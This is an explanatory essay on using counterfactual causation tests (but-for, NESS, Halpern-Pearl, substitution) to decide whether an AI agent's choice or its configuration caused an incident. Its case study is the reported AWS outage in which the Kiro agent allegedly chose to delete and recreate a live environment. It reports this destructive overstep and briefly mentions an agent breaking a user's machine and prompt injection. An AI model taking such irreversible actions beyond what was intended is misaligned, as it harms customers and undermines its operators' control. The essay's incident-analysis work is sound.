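# Counterfactual tests for deciding whether an AI's own choice or its configuration caused an incident

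## The question, and an outage that raises it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages, rather than only producing text. Companies now give agents access to live computer systems, and some agents have damaged them. In the disputes that follow, one side tends to say that the AI caused the harm, and the other that the people who set up its access did. Counterfactual tests offer a way to decide between these claims. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if some fact had been different, for instance if the agent had had narrower access or chosen another action, or if a person had been doing the same job. Courts and philosophers have long reasoned about human acts this way, but applying the method to AI agents is newer, and an outage at Amazon shows why it is harder than it looks.

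### The outage and two accounts of it

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, the service Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing division, and a region is a separate cluster of its data centres. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused the outage.

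The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the newspaper's account, based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the running set-up the service depended on, and the outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon normally required.

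Amazon replied on 20 February in an unusually sharp public post. It attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and added that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". The misconfigured access control was a role, which in cloud computing is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do its work. A spokesperson told The Stack, a trade publication, that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

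Both sides accept that Cost Explorer failed in one region in December, that the engineer's role gave broader access than anyone expected, and that Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. Amazon also does not deny that Kiro was involved. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as calling it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved".

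The cause is still disputed, and so is whether there was a second outage. The Financial Times reported one involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. In its post, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. So there seems to have been a second event of some kind, and the dispute is about where it happened.

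Nobody outside Amazon can check whether Kiro deleted a production environment, which is the most important part of the story. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that Amazon wrote an internal review of the December outage but never shared it publicly. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's post neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. The claim therefore rests on anonymous sources, though there are four of them and Amazon had the chance to deny it. Corey Quinn, who writes a newsletter about AWS, gives a more technical account in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026). He writes that Kiro ran a teardown-and-replace through CloudFormation, AWS's service for building infrastructure from templates, but he gives no source for this detail.

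*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs to find the causes of an agent's failure: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. For the December outage, the missing items would include the engineer's instruction to Kiro, the commands Kiro ran, any reasoning it produced, and the settings that determined when it had to ask for approval.

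### Configuration and choice

An agent's configuration is everything people set around the model before it acts: its permissions, instructions, tools, task and environment, and the approvals it must obtain. A permission is what the system technically lets the agent do, which may be more than anyone meant to authorise. Amazon described this gap as "broader permissions than expected". A choice is the agent's selection of one action where its configuration left others open. Calling it a choice does not imply that the agent is conscious or morally responsible. Amazon attributes the outage to part of the agent's configuration, while the newspaper's sources attribute it to a choice the agent made.

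A counterfactual supports each side. If the role had been narrower, Kiro could not have deleted the environment. If Kiro had picked a milder repair, the environment would have stayed up, however broad the role. Both statements can be true. Amazon's remark about "any developer tool" relies on a third counterfactual, about a different actor in Kiro's place, which needs a separate test.

Whether Kiro had a choice depends on the engineer's instruction, which has not been published. If the engineer told Kiro to rebuild the environment from scratch, the configuration left it little to choose. If the engineer only asked it to fix a fault, deletion was one option among several. Quinn sarcastically paraphrases Amazon's position as saying that the AI did what the human told it to do. Amazon has not said that, and the phrase in the Financial Times about the agent determining the "best course of action"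 suggests that Kiro did have a choice.

Configuration can contribute to harm in two ways. An enabling condition makes the harmful action possible; the standard example is an over-broad role. An inducing condition makes the agent more likely to choose the harmful action, as a misleading prompt or an unsolvable task may do. Ezell and colleagues do not use these terms, but their catalogue of "contextual factors" includes many of both. One enabling condition they list is excessive tool access, and they mention an agent with remote access to its user's machine that changed the system until the computer no longer worked. The inducing conditions they list include ambiguous requests, conflicting goals, web pages with false content, and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the agent will read.

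The two conditions require different evidence. Removing an enabling condition reduces the chance of harm by that route to zero, which an investigator can often establish by reading the access rules. Removing an inducing condition *I* lowers the chance of the harm *H* from P(*H* | *I*) to P(*H* | not *I*), which may still be well above zero. The rules don't give either probability, so someone has to find out how often the agent does the same thing with and without the misleading prompt.

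A later incident at Amazon involved one condition of each kind. In March 2026 Amazon disputed another Financial Times report, about outages on its retail site. It said that in one outage an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that the company's systems had then let the mistake have a broader impact than it should have. The engineer carried out the action, so the tool was advising and not working as an agent. The outdated wiki made the bad advice more likely, and the weak limits let the damage spread. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI".

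In the argument over Kiro, by contrast, almost everyone has discussed only the enabling condition. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) treats permissions as the main issue. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer interviewed by TechTarget, thought that nobody should have had that much access without peer review, "AI or not". That may well be right, but it does not explain why the agent went for deletion. An error message that pointed towards a rebuild, or an instruction to get the service clean by any means, would partly explain it. Nothing like that has come to light, but outsiders cannot rule it out without the logs.

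An AI's choice can be a cause of an incident even when its configuration explains that choice. Ezell and colleagues place an agent's "cognitive errors", such as misreading a request, closest to the incident in the causal chain, and hold that these errors arise from the agent's context and from how its developers built and trained it.

### Two senses of "autonomy"

Amazon's denial that the outage was "an AI autonomy issue" sounds like a direct answer to the Financial Times, but whether it is one depends on which of at least two senses of "autonomy" is meant.

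In the first sense, an agent is autonomous when it acts without anyone's approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. On this view, developers can set the same model with the same tools to run at any level, and a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step. Autonomy also doesn't depend on how much the agent has the power to do. In the paper's example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy.

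In the second sense, an agent is autonomous when it chooses something nobody asked for. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* quotes a definition on which an autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action", and classes a system that merely acts without human intervention as automated. A script that empties a folder every night is fully autonomous in the first sense but not at all in the second. An agent that proposes a reckless plan and then waits for human approval is autonomous only in the second sense.

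The second sense also comes in degrees. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* discusses the thesis that a system with a fixed goal lacks full autonomy because it can choose its means but not its ends. The allegation about Kiro concerns only its choice of means, namely that it picked a drastic way to fix a problem.

The two sides of the dispute use different senses. The newspaper's sources talk about selection, saying the agent judged deletion to be the best course. Amazon talks about approval, saying that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action" and that the engineer's access was too wide. Both accounts can be true, because an agent can follow every approval rule people set for it and still select a terrible plan.

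Amazon's statement settles less than it seems to, even on the question of approval. According to Kiro's documentation page *Autopilot*, the default mode lets the agent change code and make architectural decisions "without asking for approval at each step". Kiro's *Privacy and security* adds that commands do need approval by default, unless the user has put them on a list of trusted commands, where a single asterisk trusts every command. The stricter "supervised" mode adds a review of file changes but doesn't change the agent's permissions. Amazon last updated these pages in May and August 2026, so they cannot establish how Kiro worked the previous December. They do show that a product can, by default, require approval for some kinds of action and not for others.

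That leaves several possible histories of the December outage. Kiro may have asked for approval, and an engineer may have approved the deletion. Someone may have switched the approval request off beforehand, or the default may not have covered this action. In the first case, the agent had no autonomy in the approval sense, and the engineer's approval is also a candidate cause. The agent's choice of plan is a candidate cause in all of them.

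### Cause, blame and liability

Calling an incident "user error" names a cause, hints at who did wrong and, in a commercial setting, suggests who should bear the loss. These are separate questions. Finding the cause means working out what depended on what. Blame depends on what people knew, what they owed to others and what anyone could fairly expect of them. Liability, meaning who must pay or answer in law, depends on statutes and contracts. An engineer may have caused an outage without being to blame, by using a role that someone else had given overly broad permissions, and a company may have to pay for harm that none of its staff could have foreseen.

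*Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)*, AWS's guide to reviewing incidents, separates finding causes from assigning blame. Reviewers ask "why?" five times or more, and when they arrive at "human error" they must ask why the error was possible. Applied to the Financial Times account, this method identifies both Kiro's choice and its configuration as causes. Cost Explorer failed because its environment disappeared. The environment disappeared because Kiro chose to delete it, and Kiro could do so because the engineer's role allowed it and no second person had to agree. Why the role was so broad is unknown. Amazon's public statement stops at "user error", but the method requires reviewers to ask what made that error possible.

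Critics have mostly read the statement as blaming Amazon's engineers. Quinn accuses Amazon of sacrificing their reputations to protect an AI product. That accusation may be fair, but it doesn't affect whether the broad role caused the outage.

Liability is barely an issue in this case because Amazon built the agent, ran it and employed the engineer. It would be an issue for outside customers, to whom Amazon sells Kiro. Kiro's documentation makes users fully responsible for configuring trusted commands. If a customer's agent deleted a production system because of a careless entry in the list of trusted commands, that clause would matter a great deal in deciding who pays, but it would not change what caused the deletion.

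The causal answer matters in practice, first because it determines what gets fixed. If the broad role caused the outage, the remedy is a narrower role. If the agent's choice caused it, the remedy is a change to the model or its instructions, or a hard stop before destructive commands. If something in the task pushed the agent towards deletion, narrowing the role will prevent a repeat of this outage, but the next agent with enough access will face the same push. Mandatory peer review, the remedy Amazon chose, could catch a bad plan from a person or an agent. But as The Stack noted, the company did not specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers an agent's production access.

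The answer also determines which events count as AI incidents. Ezell and colleagues cite the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, which defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harms such as injury, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. This definition depends heavily on causation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), an entry in a public collection of such events, lists AI as the main cause of the Kiro outage, despite Amazon's denial.

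Companies' internal incident counts depend on the same judgment. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document for the March meeting on the retail outages at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The reliability of that claim depends on how Amazon classifies its incidents, which it has not disclosed. If it records outages like the one in December as user error, its count of AI incidents will leave them out.

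## The but-for and NESS tests of causation

Reviewers who follow AWS's guide and keep asking "why?" get a list of candidate causes but no rule for deciding which ones belong on it. Lawyers have long used the but-for test, under which X caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without X. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) traces the idea to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The test works well on the Amazon outage as the newspapers described it. It fails when a second cause would have produced the outage anyway, and legal scholars developed the NESS test largely to deal with such cases.

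### A model of the outage

A but-for claim is about a world that never existed, so making one requires a way to work out what would have happened there. Halpern, a computer scientist, uses a structural causal model. Its variables describe the situation, and its equations determine the values of some variables from the values of others. The equations run in one direction, like assignments in a computer program, so an equation that makes fire depend on lightning does not make lightning depend on fire. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, the modeller makes an intervention by replacing that variable's equation with the new value, keeping all the other equations and solving again.

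A small model of the Kiro outage, based on the Financial Times account, needs four variables, each with the value 1 for yes or 0 for no.

- *Role*: the engineer's role permits deletion of the live environment.
- *Delete*: the agent issues the deletion.
- *Review*: a second person reviews the deletion before it runs.
- *Outage*: the service goes down.

One equation connects them, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

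*Outage* = *Role* ∧ *Delete* ∧ ¬*Review*

The equation assumes that a reviewer would have stopped the deletion, though a real reviewer might not have. On the reported facts, *Role* and *Delete* were 1 and *Review* was 0, so *Outage* was 1. Each intervention below changes one variable and holds the other two fixed.

| | *Role* | *Delete* | *Review* | *Outage* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
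| Narrow the role | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Take away the agent's deletion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add a reviewer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Changing any one of the broad role, the agent's deletion and the missing review prevents the outage, so all three are but-for causes. Amazon was right that the misconfigured role was a cause, but the test does not support its further claim, "not AI", because showing that one condition was necessary does not show that another was unnecessary. For the same reason, the agent's deletion being a cause does not show that the role did not cause the outage.

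A modeller can get the answer "not AI" by excluding the agent's behaviour from the possible causes. Halpern divides variables into endogenous ones, whose values the equations determine, and exogenous ones, which the modeller takes as given. Only endogenous variables can be causes. Halpern suggests that lawyers who call lightning the cause of a forest fire and oxygen a mere "condition" may be treating oxygen as exogenous. Someone who treats an agent's behaviour the same way will conclude that only its over-broad role caused the incident, while a headline writer who takes the access rules for granted will conclude that only the AI did. Halpern considers it a strength of the method that such disputes become arguments about which model describes the world better. In the Kiro case, it is hard to see what would justify treating the deletion as exogenous, because an agent's commands, unlike the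 oxygen in a forest, vary from run to run and people can intervene on them.

 An agent's commands vary from run to run, and people can intervene on them, which is not true of the air.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law can treat human behaviour, animal behaviour and natural events as causes, but it holds only people and bodies such as companies and states responsible. The law could therefore treat an AI agent as a cause of an outage, even though no court could hold the agent responsible.

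Setting *Delete* to 0 in the table removes the deletion but doesn't settle what the agent would have done instead. Customers might have lost only a few minutes if it had restarted the service, or the same 13 hours if it had run some other destructive command. Wright and Puppe (2016) raise this problem in *Causation* by asking whether a driver who was ten miles over the limit would otherwise have been driving slower or playing golf. They write that the practical answer in law is to change only the condition at issue and work forward from there. For an agent, that means comparing the deletion with the other repairs it could have made, and an investigator should name the one used for comparison.

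### When configuration works through the choice

So far the model has no equation for the deletion. To cover inducing conditions, a fuller model adds *Push*, which is 1 if something in the agent's prompt or task points towards a rebuild. It also adds an exogenous variable for the agent's disposition in that run, which is either to never delete, to delete only if pushed, or to delete regardless. *Delete* is then 1 if the agent would delete regardless, or if it would delete only if pushed and *Push* is 1.

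Suppose the agent would delete only if pushed, and the prompt did push it. Setting *Push* to 0 makes *Delete* 0 and prevents the outage, so the prompt is a but-for cause. Setting *Delete* to 0 while leaving the prompt unchanged also prevents the outage, so the deletion is a but-for cause too, even though the agent's configuration explains why it chose to delete.

The model also gives an exact way to separate enabling from inducing conditions. With *Delete* held at 1, removing the push (an inducing condition) doesn't prevent the outage, because the push works only through the choice, but narrowing the role (an enabling condition) does. Some parts of a configuration may work both ways. If an agent checks its own permissions and leans towards deletion because it sees that it can delete, *Role* belongs in the equation for *Delete* as well as the one for *Outage*. Reading the access rules would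 reveal only the enabling effect.

Now suppose that the agent would have deleted the environment regardless of the prompt. The prompt is no longer a but-for cause, but the log would look the same, so we can't tell from a single run which disposition the agent had. Halpern allows for this kind of uncertainty by assigning probabilities to the exogenous variables, so we can talk about the probability that something was a cause.

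For illustration, imagine that the agent deletes the environment in 40% of runs with the misleading prompt and 10% without it, and that the prompt never deters a deletion. Of every 40 deletions that follow the prompt, 10 would have happened anyway. The chance that the prompt was a but-for cause of a given deletion is then 30 in 40, or 75%. In general it is

(P(*H* | *I*) − P(*H* | not *I*)) / P(*H* | *I*)

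where *I* is the inducing condition and *H* the harm. The deletion needs no such calculation, because the outage depends on it whatever the agent's disposition was.

In the extreme case, an engineer directly orders the deletion and the agent has no other option. Intervening on *Delete* then means imagining that the agent did something its configuration ruled out. The agent's act is still a but-for cause, just as the fall of a middle domino is a cause of the last one falling. But because the agent had no choice, its choice cannot have caused the incident.

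### Two credentials and a scheduled job

Suppose that the agent holds two credentials, each of which permits the deletion, and that the access check lets a command through if either one allows it. With ∨ for "or", the model becomes:

*Access* = *Credential A* ∨ *Credential B*

*Outage* = *Access* ∧ *Delete* ∧ ¬*Review*

Credentials A and B were each enough to let the command through, so neither is a but-for cause of the outage, even though removing both would have prevented it. Lawyers call this duplicative causation. Their standard example is two fires that merge and burn down a house, where either fire alone would have been enough.

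The but-for test is useful here because it shows that revoking one credential would not have saved the environment, which anyone planning a fix should know. But this doesn't mean the credential contributed nothing. By that reasoning, a company could rule out every excessive permission as a cause by issuing a second credential with the same access.

Timing creates a different problem. Suppose that the agent deletes the environment at noon, and that someone had scheduled an automatic job to delete it at one o'clock. Leaving the role and the review aside, the state of affairs at two o'clock follows from three equations:

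*Agent hits* = *Delete*

*Job hits* = *Job* ∧ ¬*Agent hits*

*Gone* = *Agent hits* ∨ *Job hits*

Here *Job* is 1 if the job runs, and *Job hits* is 1 if it finds an environment and deletes it. The agent deleted the environment first, so the job found nothing. If the agent had not deleted it, the job would have, and the environment would still have been missing at two o'clock. So the agent's deletion is not a but-for cause of the environment's absence at that time. The job is not one either, because cancelling it would have changed nothing. Lawyers call this preemption, meaning that the agent's act prevented the job's.

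One repair is to include the time in the description of the harm. The environment was missing at half past twelve, and that does depend on the agent. Wright and Puppe reject this as a general solution, arguing that anyone free to add details to the harm can turn anything into a cause. If an injury is described as an injury to a man in a hat, the hat becomes necessary for it. Including the time also doesn't help with merged fires, because there is no time gap between the two effects.

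Their objection is weaker for outages, because the length of an outage is part of the damage. Customers lost the hour between noon and one because of the agent. But the dated test covers only that hour. An investigator would still want to explain why the environment was missing at two, and the explanation is plainly that the agent had removed it.

### The NESS test

The Oxford legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the basis of a better test in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They asked whether a given condition was needed to make a set of conditions sufficient for a result. The American legal scholar Richard Wright developed this into a general test, called NESS for "necessary element of a sufficient set". In the version he gave in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) and again in 1988, a condition is a cause if and only if it was a necessary element of a set of actual prior conditions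 that was sufficient for the result.

Under the but-for test, a condition is a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. Under the NESS test, it is enough that the condition was a necessary part of one set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm, even if other sufficient sets also existed. In the two-credential example, credential A, the agent's deletion and the absence of a review were all actual conditions, and together they were sufficient for the outage. Without credential A, the other two would not have been sufficient, so credential A was a cause. The same reasoning makes credential B a cause.

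In the scheduled-job case, the agent's deletion belongs to a set of conditions that all actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome. The job belongs to no such set, because it could delete an environment at one o'clock only if one still existed then, and none did. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, applies the same reasoning to a late-arriving fire, which can burn a house down only if it arrives "while there is still a house left to burn".

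The NESS test also covers harms that many actors each contribute to slightly. Wright discusses a case in which 26 mill owners discharged sewage into a creek. No single discharge was enough to spoil the water downstream, and apparently none was necessary. But each was needed to complete some set of discharges just large enough to do the damage, so all 26 were causes. The same analysis would apply if dozens of agents overloaded a service by each sending a modest number of requests.

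*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) applies both tests to automated agents. In its example, one agent runs a loudspeaker factory and another runs a medicine factory whose waste goes untreated because the treatment plant has broken down. Once production starts, the waste from either factory is enough to deprive a village of drinking water. On the but-for test, neither agent's act is a cause, whether they start production together or hours apart. On the NESS test, both acts are causes if the agents start together, but only the earlier act is a cause if they start at different times. The paper also translates its version of the NESS test into a logic program that computes the causes from a description of the events. This method assumes a discrete and deterministic world, an assumption that a language model's behaviour does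 not meet.

Wright reports that Hart and Honoré did not apply their original version of the test to reasons for acting, or to the mere "provision of opportunities" for others to act. An over-broad permissions role is an opportunity, and a misleading prompt is at least close to a reason. If an AI agent counts as one of these "others", the original test would not apply to either part of its configuration. Wright dropped these restrictions because he thought they mixed judgments about responsibility into a question of fact. His version is better for incident analysis, since the restricted version would exclude much of the configuration before anyone had examined it.

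Courts apply different tests. According to Wright and Puppe, the US Supreme Court insisted on the but-for test in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Many other courts treat a condition as a cause if it was necessary for the harm or would have been sufficient without the competing condition. Some use phrases such as "substantial factor", which Wright and Puppe dismiss as labels for an unexplained conclusion. Wright reports in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021) that academics generally accept the NESS test and that courts increasingly do so once they know of it, though he is its leading advocate.

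### What "sufficient" means

Halpern's main objection is that the NESS test does not define "sufficient". He uses a case that Wright had also discussed. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking still look sufficient for her death, because either she lives until the poison acts and dies of it, or she has already died. Wright adds to this set of conditions that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that the addition makes the set no more sufficient for death.

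The scheduled job raises the same worry. It was due to run and had the access it needed, which seems enough to guarantee that the environment would be gone by two o'clock. Either the job would delete it, or something else would have done so first. Without the job, that outcome is no longer guaranteed. On this reading, the job passes the NESS test, which is the wrong result.

Halpern also asks where the list of conditions should end. Some people might be immune to the poison, and someone might have given Pamela an antidote. Likewise, an engineer might have cancelled the job, or the data centre might have lost power. If a sufficient set has to exclude every such possibility, nobody can write one down.

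Wright answers by distinguishing two kinds of sufficiency. Conditions are lawfully sufficient if the result is bound to follow from them somehow. A causal law is a general statement of how such results come about, and conditions are causally sufficient only if they complete the "if" part of such a law and every condition in that part actually held. Wright credits Fumerton and Kress, who pressed him on this point in *Causation and the Law* (2001), with showing him that he had to be more explicit, and he set out the distinction more fully in *The NESS Account of Natural Causation* (2011). The scheduled job was lawfully sufficient for the environment's absence but not causally sufficient, because the law for deletion by a job requires that there be something to delete.

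This gives the right verdict, but only if we already have the right causal law, one that includes that condition. Halpern objects that Wright doesn't define a causal law or say when one is relevant, and he thinks a proper definition will need structural equations. Wright has been sceptical of such equations. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, argues that the two approaches are closer than they seem. A structural equation runs from causes to effects, as Wright's causal laws do, so it can replace them. In the scheduled-job model, the missing condition is the "¬*Agent hits*" in the equation for *Job hits*.

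Beckers builds the definition up in steps. Let *C* = *c* be the possible cause and *E* = *e* the effect. A set of values is sufficient for *E* = *e* if the equation for *E* gives *e* whatever values the remaining variables take. Then *C* = *c* directly NESS-causes *E* = *e* if there is a further set of values, *W* = *w*, such that:

1. *C* = *c* and *W* = *w* both actually held;
2. {*C* = *c*, *W* = *w*} is sufficient for *E* = *e*;
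3. {*W* = *w*} is not sufficient for *E* = *e*.

*C* = *c* NESS-causes *E* = *e* along a path *p* if each step on the path directly NESS-causes the next. In the scheduled-job model, *Delete* = 1 directly NESS-causes *Agent hits* = 1, which directly NESS-causes *Gone* = 1. No such chain leads from *Job* = 1 to *Gone* = 1, because *Job hits* is 0.

This plain version fails when the agent leaves the environment alone and the job deletes it. *Delete* = 0 leads to *Agent hits* = 0, which, together with the job, leads to *Job hits* = 1 and then to *Gone* = 1. Each step is a direct NESS-cause of the next, so the agent's restraint counts as a cause of the loss, and the agent is a cause whether or not it deletes the environment.

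Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition, or CNESS, removes this result by adding a condition. *C* = *c* CNESS-causes *E* = *e* if and only if:

1. *C* = *c* NESS-causes *E* = *e* along some path *p*; and
2. for some alternative value *c′*, after the intervention *C* ← *c′*, *C* = *c′* does not NESS-cause *E* = *e* along *p* or any part of *p*.

A cause must bring about the effect by some route, and there must be at least one alternative to the cause that would not bring about the same effect by that route or any part of it. That alternative may still bring about the effect by a longer route.

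When the agent deletes the environment, the route to the loss runs through *Agent hits* alone. If the agent had held back, the loss would have come through *Job hits* as well, which is not on that route, so the deletion counts as a cause. When the agent holds back, the route runs through both variables. If it had deleted the environment instead, the loss would have come through *Agent hits*, which is part of that route, so holding back does not count as a cause. CNESS gives the ordinary answer in both versions of the story, and it still counts both credentials as causes in the earlier example.

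### The Halpern-Pearl definition and an unused permission

The best-known rival, which Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is closer to the but-for test. It has three conditions. The cause and the effect must both have happened. The effect must depend on the cause, either in the actual situation or under some contingency, meaning a setting of other variables that may differ from the real one. The cause must also contain no unnecessary parts, so "dropped a match and sneezed" does not qualify if "dropped a match" meets the first two conditions by itself.

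The condition about contingencies needs a limit, or almost anything would count as a cause. With the candidate cause in place, the effect must still occur under the contingency, even if the modeller resets variables on the causal path to their actual values. This limit rules out the scheduled job as a cause. If the agent had held back, the loss would depend on the job. But *Job hits* was actually 0, and once the modeller resets it to 0, the environment survives.

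On the two credentials, the definition agrees with NESS: each one matters under the contingency that the other is absent. Beckers gives an abstract case in which they disagree, and it translates neatly into permissions. Suppose that a clean-up job with its own access runs whenever the agent has not deleted the environment:

*Gone* = (*Role* ∧ *Delete*) ∨ *Job*

*Job* = ¬*Delete*

The agent's role is broad, but the agent deletes nothing, and the job removes the environment. The role is not a cause under the NESS test, because the job is sufficient by itself and nobody uses the role. The role is a cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition, because if the agent had issued the deletion, the job would not have run and the loss would have depended on the role. The definition's limit on contingencies does not exclude this one.

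NESS is surely right about this case, since a permission that nobody used did not delete anything. But the disagreement goes away if the model has a separate variable for whether the agent's own deletion took effect. Resetting that variable to its actual value of 0 blocks the role just as it blocked the scheduled job. So the choice of variables can matter more than the choice of definition.

Whether an action counts as a cause can also depend on which alternatives the model includes. Halpern takes an example from Wright in which two defendants discharge 15 and 13 units of effluent, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. The smaller discharge is a cause if the other defendant could have released 4 units, for example, but not if that defendant could only release all 15 units or none. Halpern suggests including the options that the defendant really had. For an AI agent, these are the actions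 that its configuration left open.

Sarmiento and colleagues object to any use of contingencies. They argue that an investigation of causes should stick to facts, and that this definition relies on combinations of events that the equations rule out. They quote Halpern conceding, about one such step, that "I am sort of violating the way the world works". The objection is fair, but it also applies in part to CNESS, which needs an intervention to compare the actual value with another. Only plain NESS avoids imagined alternatives, and as a result it counts the agent's restraint as a cause.

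### Missing safeguards

One of the three causes in the first model was that nobody reviewed the deletion. Some philosophers deny that an absence can cause anything. John Stuart Mill, whose account of causation underlies the NESS test, held that nothing can come from a mere negation, but he still included absences among the conditions that a result requires. Absences matter because they let a harmful process run. In a structural model an absence is a variable with the value 0, and the missing review passes the but-for and NESS tests in the same way as the role.

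The harder problem is that so many absences could count as causes. Halpern asks whether the causes of a patient's untreated illness include the inaction of 99 other doctors who also did not treat him. By the same logic, the causes of the outage would include the inaction of thousands of Amazon employees who did not review the deletion. A model avoids listing them all only because someone decides which absences get a variable. Amazon normally required a second person's approval, which is a good reason to include the missing review. That reason comes from a rule about what people should do, but once the missing review is in the model, whether the outage depended on it is a question of fact.

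The but-for test can also miss both causes when two safeguards are missing. Suppose that a quick recovery needs both a stored template and a recent backup, and the company has neither. Supplying only one would not have shortened the outage, so neither absence is a but-for cause of its length. Both are causes under the NESS test, since each was enough to prevent a quick recovery. Hart and Honoré reached the same conclusion about a fire that breaks out because two people each fail to turn off a switch, when both switches had to be off to prevent it.

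The result changes if one safeguard matters only after someone tries to use it. Wright discusses a case in which a rental company failed to repair a car's brakes and the driver never applied them. The court held that the bad brakes did not cause the accident, and Wright agrees, because the state of the brakes matters only once somebody presses the pedal. A similar case involving an AI agent would be one where the approval tool was broken but nobody submitted the change for approval. On Wright's view, the failure to submit the change would be a cause of the incident, but the broken tool would not.

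Beckers's formal version does not automatically give Wright's answer. If both inputs to the equation *Blocked* = *Submitted* ∧ *Tool works* are 0, each zero is enough to leave the change unblocked, so both are NESS-causes. To get Wright's answer, the modeller has to add a variable for the tool failing in use, which can be 1 only if someone submits the change. Enno Fischer's *Broken brakes and dreaming drivers* (2024) argues more generally that such definitions can help lawyers only if someone can supply a suitable model of the case.

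Wright makes an exception for people who do not try to use a safeguard because they know it is missing or broken. The December outage seems to fit this exception. According to the Financial Times, the engineers did not need a second approval, so they had no reason to ask for one. If that is right, the missing requirement was a cause. The failure to ask would have been the cause if someone had ignored an existing requirement.

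### What would take a cause off the list

On the reported facts, the permission and the agent's deletion both pass every test described so far, and the same will be true of most incidents in which an agent uses access it should not have had. The deletion would not count as a cause if an engineer had typed the command, or if the environment was already gone when Kiro's command arrived. The permission would not count as a cause if the command had run under some other credential. Amazon has published no evidence of any of these.

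None of the tests ranks the causes that pass. Halpern does define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on that cause. In the first model, *N* is 0 for the role, the deletion and the missing review, so all three score 1. With two duplicate credentials, each credential scores 1/2, while the agent's deletion still scores 1. A company could lower an excessive permission's score by granting duplicates of it, so the score is a poor guide to whether the permissions or the agent mattered more.

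## Substituting a person or a script for the AI

The but-for and NESS tests check whether the outage depended on the agent's deletion. Amazon's remark that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool" raises the separate question of whether an engineer or an ordinary script in Kiro's place would have done the same damage. The substitution test tries to answer this by keeping the configuration fixed, replacing the AI with a reference actor, and checking whether the harm would still have happened. Safety managers have applied a version of it to people since the 1990s.

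### A test for pilots and technicians

Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, credits the test to Neil Johnston, who described it in the aviation magazine *Flight Deck* in 1995. An investigator imagines replacing the person involved with someone in the same line of work who has similar qualifications and experience. The investigator then asks whether the replacement would probably have acted differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time. If not, Johnston thought, blaming the individual would only hide faults in the system. Reason suggests also asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have made the same or a similar mistake.

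Reason built the substitution test into a decision tree for judging unsafe acts. An investigator first asks whether the person intended the act and its consequences, then whether drugs or alcohol played a part, then whether the person knowingly broke safe procedures, and then applies the test. If a comparable person would have made the same error, the error is probably blameless. If not, the investigator asks whether poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains the difference, and suspects negligence only when none of them does. Reason thinks perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless. Other organisations have since adapted the tree. NHS Improvement included a substitution test in a guide for the English health service, and Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, has a chart that compares the person with a peer group.

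One of Reason's cases shows that failing the test does not establish blame. A technician miswired a signal box and so contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster. He fails the test because a properly trained technician would have done the wiring differently. But he was hardworking and largely self-taught, nobody had trained or supervised him adequately, and the official inquiry found that the underlying problems lay with the system. The railway had caused the difference that the test found between him and his peers.

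An AI agent can fail the test in the same way. If a competent engineer would have left the environment alone, something about the agent helped cause the incident, possibly the way its developer trained it. Whether the developer should have trained it better is a separate question about blame.

### Running the test on an AI agent

Johnston's test is a thought experiment, since nobody can put a second pilot through the same flight. With an AI agent, an investigator can often run the comparison for real:

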